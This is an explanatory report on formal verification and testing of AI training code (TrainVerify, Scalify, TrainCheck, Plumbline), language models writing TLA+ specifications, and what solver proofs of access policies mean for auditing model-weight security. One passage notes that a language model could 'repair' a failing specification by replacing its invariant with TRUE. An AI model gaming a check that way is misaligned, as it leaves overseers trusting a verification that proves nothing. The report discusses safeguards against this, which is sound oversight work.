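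Jobs that restart at the same time can also keep each other from recovering. Suppose a job needs two minutes to load its checkpoint when no other job is using the storage, and the orchestrator restarts any job that hasn't loaded after three. If a storage fault stops two such jobs, they both start loading again together. Each gets half the bandwidth and needs four minutes, so the orchestrator restarts both after three, and the cycle repeats. A simulation with realistic loading times would reveal the problem, and the orchestrator could avoid it by restarting one job at a time.

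The company should also test this on real machines. AWS is building tests of how EC2's server manager recovers, and Amazon's shopping site ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. An AI developer could interrupt storage on a test cluster while several jobs are running and check that they all resume.

Craig Howard also recommends designing systems that can keep running in their current state when the software managing them fails. Azure Front Door's servers can now keep handling traffic with their old configuration if the process that updates them crashes. The workers in an AI training job could likewise continue without the orchestrator until one of them fails. The tools for repairing the orchestrator should also work without it.

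## Can formal methods keep up with machine learning research code?

Formal methods can keep up with the parts of training code whose purpose stays fixed while the code changes, such as splitting a model across chips or saving and reloading its state. They work less well for experimental model code because people may not yet know exactly what it should compute. Several new tools partly avoid this problem by comparing training code with a simpler version of the same computation. Language models are making specifications easier to write, but a person still has to check that a specification describes the intended behavior.

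### Why research code is a hard case

Researchers may change a model's code every day, often before anyone has written down what it should do. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate that the software beneath a training run contains millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. Compilers generate some of the GPU code, so checking the Python doesn't cover everything that runs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls these compilers a critical but understudied part of AI software.

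Errors in machine-learning research code often don't cause a crash. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four machine-learning frameworks, in which about a quarter produced wrong results without crashing. During the training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, copies of the weights on different GPUs silently diverged while the loss, the usual measure of training error, looked normal. The team took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause, according to *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Ten days on BLOOM's 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours.

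### What the checks cost

ShardStore's first models and tests took two experts nine months and a third expert three months, or 21 person-months. The table compares the size of the checks with the size of the code they cover, using figures from earlier sections.

| Software | Method | Lines of specification, proof or checks per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| ShardStore | Tests against reference models | 0.2 |
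| Cedar | Proofs about a model, tests of the real code | 0.5 |
| CCF's consensus protocol | TLA+ model, compared with traces | 0.5 |
| CapybaraKV | Proof of the code | 2.6 |
| AWS authorization engine | Proof of the code | 4.2 |
| Three Kubernetes controllers | Proof of the code | 4.5–7.4 |

The proofs for the verified storage systems that Bornholt and colleagues cite are in a similar range, at 3 to 10 times the length of the implementation. Line counts are a crude measure, because a line of proof usually takes more thought than a line of test code. But if checks grow in proportion to the code, 100 new lines need about 20 lines of checks at ShardStore's ratio and 260 to 740 at the ratios of the verified programs. A researcher who may discard those 100 lines next week has little reason to write the proof.

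ShardStore's code also changed constantly, and its models stayed current mainly because changing the code without updating the model broke the build. The experts worked on one component at a time and chose components whose interfaces had settled, so they rarely had to rewrite a model. After the first component's tests found bugs, the engineers themselves asked for the tests to block releases. Reviewers now routinely ask whether new concurrent code needs a test that controls the order in which its threads run.

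Some of these conditions probably hold in an AI laboratory. A checkpoint library has a stable interface because callers save a state and later load it, however often the model changes. A job controller's interface is similarly stable, but those of experimental layers and loss functions are not. A laboratory may not release its training code on a schedule, but it could use the start of a long run as the gate. Few researchers would accept the same gate before a one-hour experiment, and they have less to lose if it goes wrong.

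### Proving that a split model is the same model

A natural specification for parallel training is that many GPUs together should compute what one very large GPU would have computed. When a researcher changes the model, the specification changes with it, so nobody has to write it separately.

Suppose a layer multiplies inputs 2 and 3 by weights 4 and 5 and adds the results, giving 8 + 15 = 23. If the work is split across two GPUs, one computes 8 and the other 15. They then perform an all-reduce, which adds the partial results and gives every GPU the total. If a programmer forgets the all-reduce, one GPU continues with 8 and the other with 15, instead of 23.

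A test could catch this simple error, but the poster for *TrainVerify* (2025) points out that at full scale, no single GPU can run a large model to provide the right answer, and rounding makes even correct results differ slightly. *TrainVerify* instead replaces the numbers with symbols and proves that the parallel plan is equivalent to the original model. It works through the plan in stages and shrinks the tensors to keep the formulas manageable. Lu and colleagues verified the training plans of Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it can't show whether rounding errors will destabilise training.

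Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, describe a faster tool, Scalify. It takes two computational graphs, one for a single device and one for many. A computational graph lists a model's operations and how data flows between them. Scalify then applies rules that, in simplified form, look like this:

```
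partial(z, z')  if  split(x, x') and split(y, y')
                    and z = x * y and z' = x' * y'
same(z, z'')    if  partial(z, z') and z'' = allReduce(z')
```

Under the first rule, multiplying split inputs by split weights gives each device a partial result. Under the second, an all-reduce turns the partial results into the full one. Scalify groups expressions it has shown to be equal, and if the outputs of both graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent. If the all-reduce is missing, the next step adds a partial result to something else. No rule covers that step, so Scalify reports its line of code.

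A large model repeats nearly identical layers, so Scalify can reuse its work from one layer to the next. It checked the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues say that TrainVerify takes days on that model, but they are describing a competing tool. They also tested Scalify only on graphs for running a finished model, which don't include the gradient calculations that training adds.

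Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the team recreated and missed the other two because they arise outside the graph. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software for running models on its own AI chips. The paper says at one point that a successful check eliminates the possibility of software bugs, but its limitations section rightly excludes scheduling errors and errors that occur before the graph exists.

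Scalify can raise false alarms when it lacks the rule it needs to verify a correct graph. About 6,500 of its 9,000 lines of code encode rules and support for particular operations. Adding one new way of splitting a model took two rules and 30 lines, but Zulkifli and colleagues expect some other methods to need more work. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) tries to reduce this work by discovering rules during the check, and also compares implementations from different frameworks.

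### Learning what a healthy run looks like

TrainCheck, Jiang and colleagues' tool, infers invariants from training programs believed to be correct, so it doesn't need a specification or a second version of the model. It records function calls and variable values in those programs, infers the invariants from these records, and checks new runs against them. For BLOOM, a useful invariant would have been that every copy of the same weights stays identical.

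Researchers recreated 20 real training errors that had raised no alarm. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration, while existing methods detected two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models automated tool detects silent errors in deep learning training* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries.

However, an inferred invariant may hold in the examples only by coincidence. If every example program kept its learning rate constant, TrainCheck could infer that learning rates never change and flag a correct program that lowers its rate over time. If every example contained the same error, the inferred invariant could include that error. The method therefore suits common training code better than deliberately unusual experiments.

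*torchtest2* (2026) describes a smaller tool that a researcher can run before any training pipeline exists. It takes a model and one batch of data and checks properties that its developers wrote by hand. It can check, for instance, whether the model's parameters change after a training step and whether one example in the batch wrongly affects another.

### Sixty-one problems at Amazon

Plumbline is an Amazon system that checks each part of a training job against a reference that the code under test didn't produce. Most of its checks are differential tests, and it isn't a proof system.

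Several of the checks are exact and take little compute. Before loading a checkpoint, Plumbline fills every parameter with an invalid number, so any parameter the loader skips is easy to see. To test the export of a trained model, it runs one training step with the learning rate set to zero. The weights shouldn't change, so the exported file must match the original bit for bit.

Gradients can't match exactly, so Plumbline measures their relative error against a slower, more precise reference:

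s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖

Here g is the gradient from the code under test and g<sub>ref</sub> is the reference gradient. The check fails if s is more than four times the normal noise. Plumbline sets the noise to the larger of two differences, one between two identical runs and the other between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of the reference. If these are 0.5% and 1%, the limit on s is 4%.

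In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on 13 combinations of five models and three training frameworks. The recommended training setups ranged from 8 to 128 GPUs. They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. Some of the errors were large:

| Problem | Effect |
|---|---|
| The loader swapped rows and columns in a matrix of each of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts | The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but still fell |
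| The training data for GLM-5.3-Flash excluded the token that ends a reply from the loss | The model didn't learn when to stop |
| The optimizer stored weights in 16-bit numbers that were too coarse for small updates | 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same |
| The optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash lost its step count after a restart | The loss differed by up to 3.7%, compared with 0.02% between normal runs |

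The matrices in the first row are square, so checking their dimensions couldn't reveal the mistake. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that also passed Plumbline's checks for stable training. The checks that compare a single part with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32.

The results are less impressive if only new discoveries count. Amazon's team fixed or reported 42 of the 61 problems upstream or found that others already had, and it was the first to raise only 8 of them. But learning about an old bug still helps a team that is about to start a long run.

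The evidence on false alarms covers only the gradient check, for three models on three frameworks. In runs with no known defect, the error reached 3.44 times the noise, close to the limit of 4. The known defects that the check caught produced errors of at least 4.35 times the noise. That figure excludes any defect whose error was small enough to pass, so it doesn't show how many defects the check misses.

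Plumbline also needs a trusted reference implementation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had none in Hugging Face's widely used model library, so the gradient check had nothing to compare its layers with. A laboratory inventing a new architecture would have this problem from the start. It could write a slow, simple version of each new layer and test the fast version against it, as ShardStore's engineers do with their hash map. This would take extra work, but far less than a proof, and the simple version would also record what the researcher intended.

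### Which AI developers use these methods?

Amazon provides the clearest published example because it runs Plumbline in production. TrainVerify has authors from Microsoft Research, but its published results come from a research evaluation.

Other published accounts describe ordinary comparisons. *AdNanny* (2026) describes an advertising model adapted from DeepSeek-R1. Before training it, the developers matched their trainer's numerical settings to a reference implementation and compared scores on public benchmarks. The scores differed by 0.64 points on one coding test and 0.24 on a general-knowledge test. The developers also compared training results on one of their own tasks. These comparisons are a sensible way to find large errors, but Amazon's results suggest that they could miss a fault that affects only certain documents or appears only after a restart.

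*TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate tensors of a distributed program against a reference. It uses a mathematical bound on rounding error to decide which differences are suspicious.

All these software checks can pass on a cluster with a defective chip. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) reports that some faulty GPUs pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. ByteDance therefore reruns the exact workload that went wrong, and has dealt with 40 such incidents in production this way.

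### Can language models write the specifications?

Open-weight models with no special training do badly at TLA+. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) cite results for 25 such models, where an average of 8.6% of generated specifications passed the TLC model checker. They trained a model with 20 billion parameters to repair its own rejected specifications, and it passed on 9 of 30 new problems. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The training took less than seven hours on two GPUs, so the result is better evidence of what a small model can do with little training than of what the best models can do.

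Stronger models also struggle when they must get everything right at once. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for an inductive invariant, the kind of condition that lets a proof cover any number of machines. The protocol was a version of the commit protocol from the TLA+ example. Claude did not find one in 44 attempts, even though a model checker returned a counterexample after each attempt. It often included a false condition, such as that the coordinator never orders an abort once every machine has voted yes. That condition is false because a machine in this protocol can vote yes and then crash.

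Cao and colleagues then used a conventional verification algorithm to direct Claude. The algorithm found one problematic state at a time, prompted Claude for conditions that would exclude it, and tested every suggestion. This took two calls to Claude and 171 seconds. The same method worked on all 29 protocols they tried, including one that four earlier tools hadn't solved. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may need less help.

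In the PaxosLease study, Trencséni reports that language models produced much of the TLA+, the machine-checked proofs and the comparison with old source code. He reviewed their work line by line, and the process took months. He had co-invented the protocol, so he was unusually well placed to notice mistakes.

He credits the models with making revisions easy enough that he could rerun the checks after each change. But a full run takes more than 40 hours on a four-core server, which is too slow for code that changes daily. Some of the largest searches may also have missed states. To save memory, TLC stores only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state, so it can skip a new state whose fingerprint matches an earlier one's. By TLC's estimate, one search of 2.4 billion states almost certainly skipped at least one. A team could run small configurations on every change and large ones on weekends.

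### A valid specification of the wrong thing

In the work of Cao and colleagues, Claude's mistakes did no harm because the algorithm rejected any suggestion that failed its tests. A mistake in the property being proved is more dangerous, because a model checker has nothing to compare the property with. For example, a language model could "repair" a failing specification by replacing its invariant with `TRUE`.

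Spencer and colleagues guard against this by slightly changing the invariant after it passes. If TLC still finds no violation, they reject the original invariant as probably empty. For example, if a counter should stay between 0 and N, changing the range to 1 to N correctly makes the check fail at once.

This test can't tell whether the invariant is the one the engineer needed. In the example of the stalled training coordinator, a language model might propose:

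```
latest \in {0, 100, 200}
```

This condition is true in every state of the model, and changing it to exclude 0 immediately produces a violation, so it passes the test. But it allows LATEST to point to step 100 after the cleaner has deleted that checkpoint. The correct invariant, `latest \in saved`, is just as short and easy to read. An engineer who reviews only a few lines of a generated specification should probably start with the properties.

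The description of the system can also be wrong. For example, ChatGPT's model of the DynamoDB outage treated several steps as one, which hid the race condition. The usual precaution is to break the design on purpose. Trencséni automated this with a script that weakens one rule of the protocol at a time, after which TLC must find a case where two machines hold the same lease. A company could also require a generated model to reproduce a bug that its engineers have already fixed.

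These precautions matter more as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. If the same model writes a program and its specification, it may misunderstand the task in the same way both times, and the program will then match its specification even though both are wrong.

An independent reference reduces that risk. Wen and colleagues mention ForgeTrain, in which a coding agent builds a training engine without human involvement. The engine must match a trusted framework bit for bit on selected tensors before the agent starts optimizing it. In Plumbline, an agent chooses which checks to run but can't change the rules for passing them. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. Amazon's team plans to automate more of this process and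 have the agent propose new checks, which would make it more important that someone other than the agent decides what counts as a pass.

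## What does a proof tell an auditor?

A solver proof shows an auditor that a set of policies allowed no forbidden request at the moment the tool read them. A conventional audit instead establishes that a company had certain safeguards and generally used them over several months. No major audit scheme for cloud services seems to have a rule for accepting solver proofs. But FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, now favours automated evidence, which could include them. Such a proof would address only a few of the ways an attacker could steal model weights.

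### Samples over a year, or every request at one moment

Cloud customers rarely inspect their provider themselves. They rely on an attestation, which is an independent assessor's report on the provider's controls, the safeguards it claims to operate.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Time covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An auditor's opinion that the stated controls suited their purpose and worked | Usually 3 to 12 months | Mostly samples |
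| ISO 27001 certificate | The company manages information-security risks in the way the standard requires | Normally three years, with yearly checks | Mostly samples |
| FedRAMP certification | A cloud service meets the US government's security rules | Continuing, with regular assessments | Samples or complete automated checks |
| Solver result | The policies allow no request that breaks a stated property | One moment | Every request in the model |

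Suppose a company changed access to its model weights 1,000 times in a year, 10 of them without approval. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has about a 22% chance of picking any of the 10. A solver covers every request the policies could allow. But its proof doesn't show whether a manager approved a change, or whether someone opened the bucket that stores the weights for an afternoon and then closed it again.

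AWS drew a similar contrast in 2019. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a post on All Things Distributed, describes how a proof might show that no weak encryption key exists anywhere in a system. The post calls this a much higher standard than "reasonable assurance", the auditor's traditional goal.

### Proofs as evidence at AWS and Stedi

*Formal reasoning about the security of amazon web services* (Byron Cook of AWS, 2018) reports on tools that increase assurance in AWS's own infrastructure and help customers secure theirs. *One-Click Formal Methods* describes AWS tools that can prove whether access controls meet governance rules. Backes and colleagues report that AWS also uses its network analyser, Tiros, to automate compliance checks for many of its own services.

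These accounts show that AWS produces evidence in this way, but not that an auditor has accepted a proof in place of the usual tests. The most direct link to an assessor is a session that AWS planned with Coalfire, one of its independent assessors, for its 2019 security conference. All Things Distributed reported that AWS's auditors were excited about the idea, but presented automated compliance verification as a future plan.

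Cedar's proofs are easier for an outsider to check, because AWS has published them and an assessor can rerun them. They cover the model of the Cedar engine, so the assessor would still have to examine the rules a particular company has written.

The clearest account from an AWS customer comes from Stedi, a company that stores and processes other businesses' data. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, set out to prove that no Stedi employee can ever reach customers' data. They built their own analyser on the solver Z3. It compares a role with a set of requests, T, and returns one of three results:

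```
allowed:       the role may make every request in T
prohibited:    the role may make no request in T
inconclusive:  neither of these holds, or both do
```

Both hold if T is empty, for example. Neither holds if the role may make some of the requests but not others.

In one test, T consisted of reading and writing any file in S3. Jeon and colleagues expected three allowed roles and no inconclusive ones, but the analyser found one inconclusive role, which could read any file but couldn't write. They concluded that there was too little evidence for a definite answer. For a claim about who can see customers' data, though, the answer was definite, because this role could read it. An auditor should therefore ask about reading and writing separately, and about who can use the three expected roles.

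The analyser has two larger gaps. First, it ignores conditions in policies. Ignoring a condition on an allow statement makes access look broader than it is, which at worst causes a false alarm. Ignoring one on a deny statement can make the analyser miss someone who has access. For example, if a policy denies reads from outside the office, the analyser would treat it as denying all reads and could miss readers inside the office. Second, it leaves out policies attached to resources, such as bucket policies, so it can't detect a bucket that shares its files with another account. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged both gaps and planned to address them. Until they do, their analysis doesn't support the word "never" in Stedi's claim.

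Stedi also simplifies the question by copying its organisation-wide policies into each customer's account and checking only the roles there, so that it doesn't have to trace chains in which one role assumes another. An auditor would have to confirm that the copies are complete and current.

### FedRAMP's move to automated evidence

FedRAMP has long relied on documents about controls from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report from a participant in a FedRAMP pilot, says this manual, point-in-time approach has struggled to keep pace with cloud software. The pilot, called 20x, replaced the controls with Key Security Indicators, measurable outcomes that a provider must demonstrate. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), an assessor's guide, describes this as a shift from checking individual controls to demonstrating the intent behind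 them.

In the pilot's second phase, providers had to validate at least 70% of the indicators automatically, according to AWS. They also had to supply the evidence in human-readable and machine-readable forms. In June 2026, FedRAMP published new rules that apply to everyone from 1 January 2027. The older, control-based route will close to new applicants on 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

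Under FedRAMP, assessors check whether the provider implemented what it documented (verification) and whether the implementation produces the intended results (validation). A solver can help with validation. If the company has documented that only the training job may read the weights, the solver can determine whether the access policies have that effect.

The guidance tells assessors to use quantitative evidence where it answers the question, and its examples include a complete set of automated checks. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) notes that many services with effective automation don't need representative sampling. Neither passage mentions formal proofs. An assessor could probably count a solver result as quantitative evidence, but would still have to inspect the system and talk to its engineers about how it might fail.

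Formal evidence is established in product certification. The highest assurance level of ISO 15408, better known as the Common Criteria, requires a formally verified design. This requirement suits a smart card, whose design stays fixed after certification, much better than access policies that may change several times a day.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, and defines five security levels. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL5 might stop the most important operations of the most capable states. RAND presented the levels as guidance and said explicitly that they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

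The table sorts RAND's vectors by whether a proof about access policies or network configuration would help. The sorting is an inference from how these tools work.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Where a policy or network proof helps |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | None |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Partly with one: finding how an intruder could gain further permissions |
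| Undermining the access control system | 4 | None |
| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Directly with incorrect configuration; partly with extra copies and alternative ways in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | None |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | None |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | None |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | None |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion | 5 | Partly with one: listing who has approved access |

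The proofs help with 5 of the 38 vectors, only one of them directly. This count doesn't measure risk, because a configuration error is far more likely than a military takeover of a data centre. Other kinds of proof could help with some of the other vectors. For instance, proving an authorization engine correct reduces the risk of a flaw in the access control system, and RAND's SL5 includes formal verification of key hardware.

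An auditor working from RAND's levels would probably first ask where every copy of the weights is, since RAND expects companies to monitor copies from SL2 onwards. The next question is who can read each copy and through what software. A solver is most useful here. It can count the readers, but it can't determine how many there should be. RAND's experts disagreed about the right number, and some wanted it reduced to the low tens.

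The auditor would then have to examine hardware, buildings, suppliers and staff by other means. For SL4, RAND also recommends that companies try to steal their own weights, and that they comply with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP now calls the High level class D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

### What has followed RAND's report

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has started to turn that level into specific controls, presented as additions to NIST's catalogue. The first draft covers measures that take years to prepare. It puts model weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connections, where only tested and signed code may run.

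Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. The draft doesn't specify a rate, but at one megabit per second, copying the K2 Team's 758 GB of weights would take 70 days. The limit would still work with badly written access policies, whereas a policy proof depends on many other parts of the system working correctly.

The draft doesn't ask for proofs about access policies. Its closest suggestion is that companies could let the chips run only operations that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. A company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

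RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack vectors and five new levels. Policy proofs would be even less useful here, because a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal an insight.

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. Lawmakers have begun to add pressure. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a state registry of AI auditors. It is unclear whether an auditor under either measure could rely on a solver result. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to state which attackers their security should withstand and to protect their weights accordingly. It doesn't appear to require formal proofs or rule them out. A registry could help a company find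 an auditor, but the auditor would still need to understand what the solver had checked.

### A record for "only TrainJob can read these weights"

A developer could start producing useful evidence before any law or standard asks for it. Take the weights bucket from the earlier example, whose policy denies reads to every role except TrainJob, and suppose the company has extended that deny statement to older versions of the files. A record of the proof might look like this, with invented dates and version numbers:

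| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Only TrainJob can read the files under `weights/` in this bucket through S3 |
| Property | No other principal can use `s3:GetObject` or `s3:GetObjectVersion` on these files |
| Result | The solver found no request that breaks the property |
| Control checks | TrainJob can read the files; without the deny statement, the solver finds that Debug can too |
| Configuration snapshot | Cryptographic hashes of the bucket's policy and of every role's policy in both accounts |
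| Date | 1 December 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Tool | Analyser 4.2 with solver 1.3 |
| Assumptions | S3 checks every read with AWS's authorization engine, and the engine follows the rules in the model |
| Outside the claim | Who can act as TrainJob or edit the policies; other copies; machines that have loaded the weights |
| What would invalidate it | A change to the bucket's policy; a new S3 action that returns a file's contents; an error in the tool or model |

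The control checks guard against an empty result, such as one from a query with a misspelled folder name.

Changes to other roles wouldn't invalidate this record, because the deny statement overrides those roles' policies. An auditor should prefer proofs like this one, which depend on a few stable rules.

The record still covers only one moment, while an annual audit covers a year. A company that runs the check every morning would have 365 records but no evidence about the hours between them. An administrator could remove the deny statement at 10:00, copy the weights and restore the statement by 11:00.

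The company could instead run the check before each policy change takes effect and reject any change that fails. The auditor would then compare AWS's log of policy changes with the company's records of passed checks. If the log listed 40 changes to the bucket's policy and the company had only 39 such records, at least one change must have bypassed the check. This comparison would cover every logged change, so the auditor wouldn't need to sample them.

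The records themselves need protection. For FedRAMP evidence, AWS describes an archive that sorts files by date, links each file to the check that produced it, and uses locks and stored versions to make tampering evident. The people who can edit the weights bucket's policy shouldn't control such an archive.

The company should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, including an "unknown" result from the solver. FedRAMP found that clear failure criteria helped speed up reviews in its pilot. Failed checks belong in the archive too, because FedRAMP requires assessors to include failures and disputes in their summaries.

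An auditor shouldn't rely only on records that the company has selected. They could add an unauthorised reader to a copy of the configuration and check that the tool finds it. But AWS would still have written the authorisation engine, the model of its rules and probably the analyser, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three. Trying to read a dummy file using several test accounts would provide some independent evidence.

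### When "proven" is read as "secure"

Suppose an intruder bribes an engineer who is allowed to start training jobs. The engineer changes the training code to copy the weights elsewhere, and TrainJob runs it. Every statement in the record above is still true, because TrainJob was the only role that read the files. A board member who remembers only that the company has "proven" its access controls could easily think the weights were safe from this kind of theft.

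AWS's language makes such a misunderstanding more likely. All Things Distributed wrote in 2019 that provable security gives the "highest level of assurance possible" for critical characteristics such as access policies. That may be fair for a precise question about the policies themselves, but RAND warns that strong security against one category of attack doesn't protect a company from the others.

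Readers can misunderstand conventional attestations in the same way, since a SOC 2 report doesn't show that a company is secure either. But the word "proof" may be more misleading, because it sounds final and few readers can check the formula. An auditor can reduce the risk by stating the limits in the same sentence as the result: "At 09:00 on 1 December, AWS's policies allowed only TrainJob to read this copy of the weights through S3." The auditor can then spend less time testing individual roles and more time finding out who can change what TrainJob runs.
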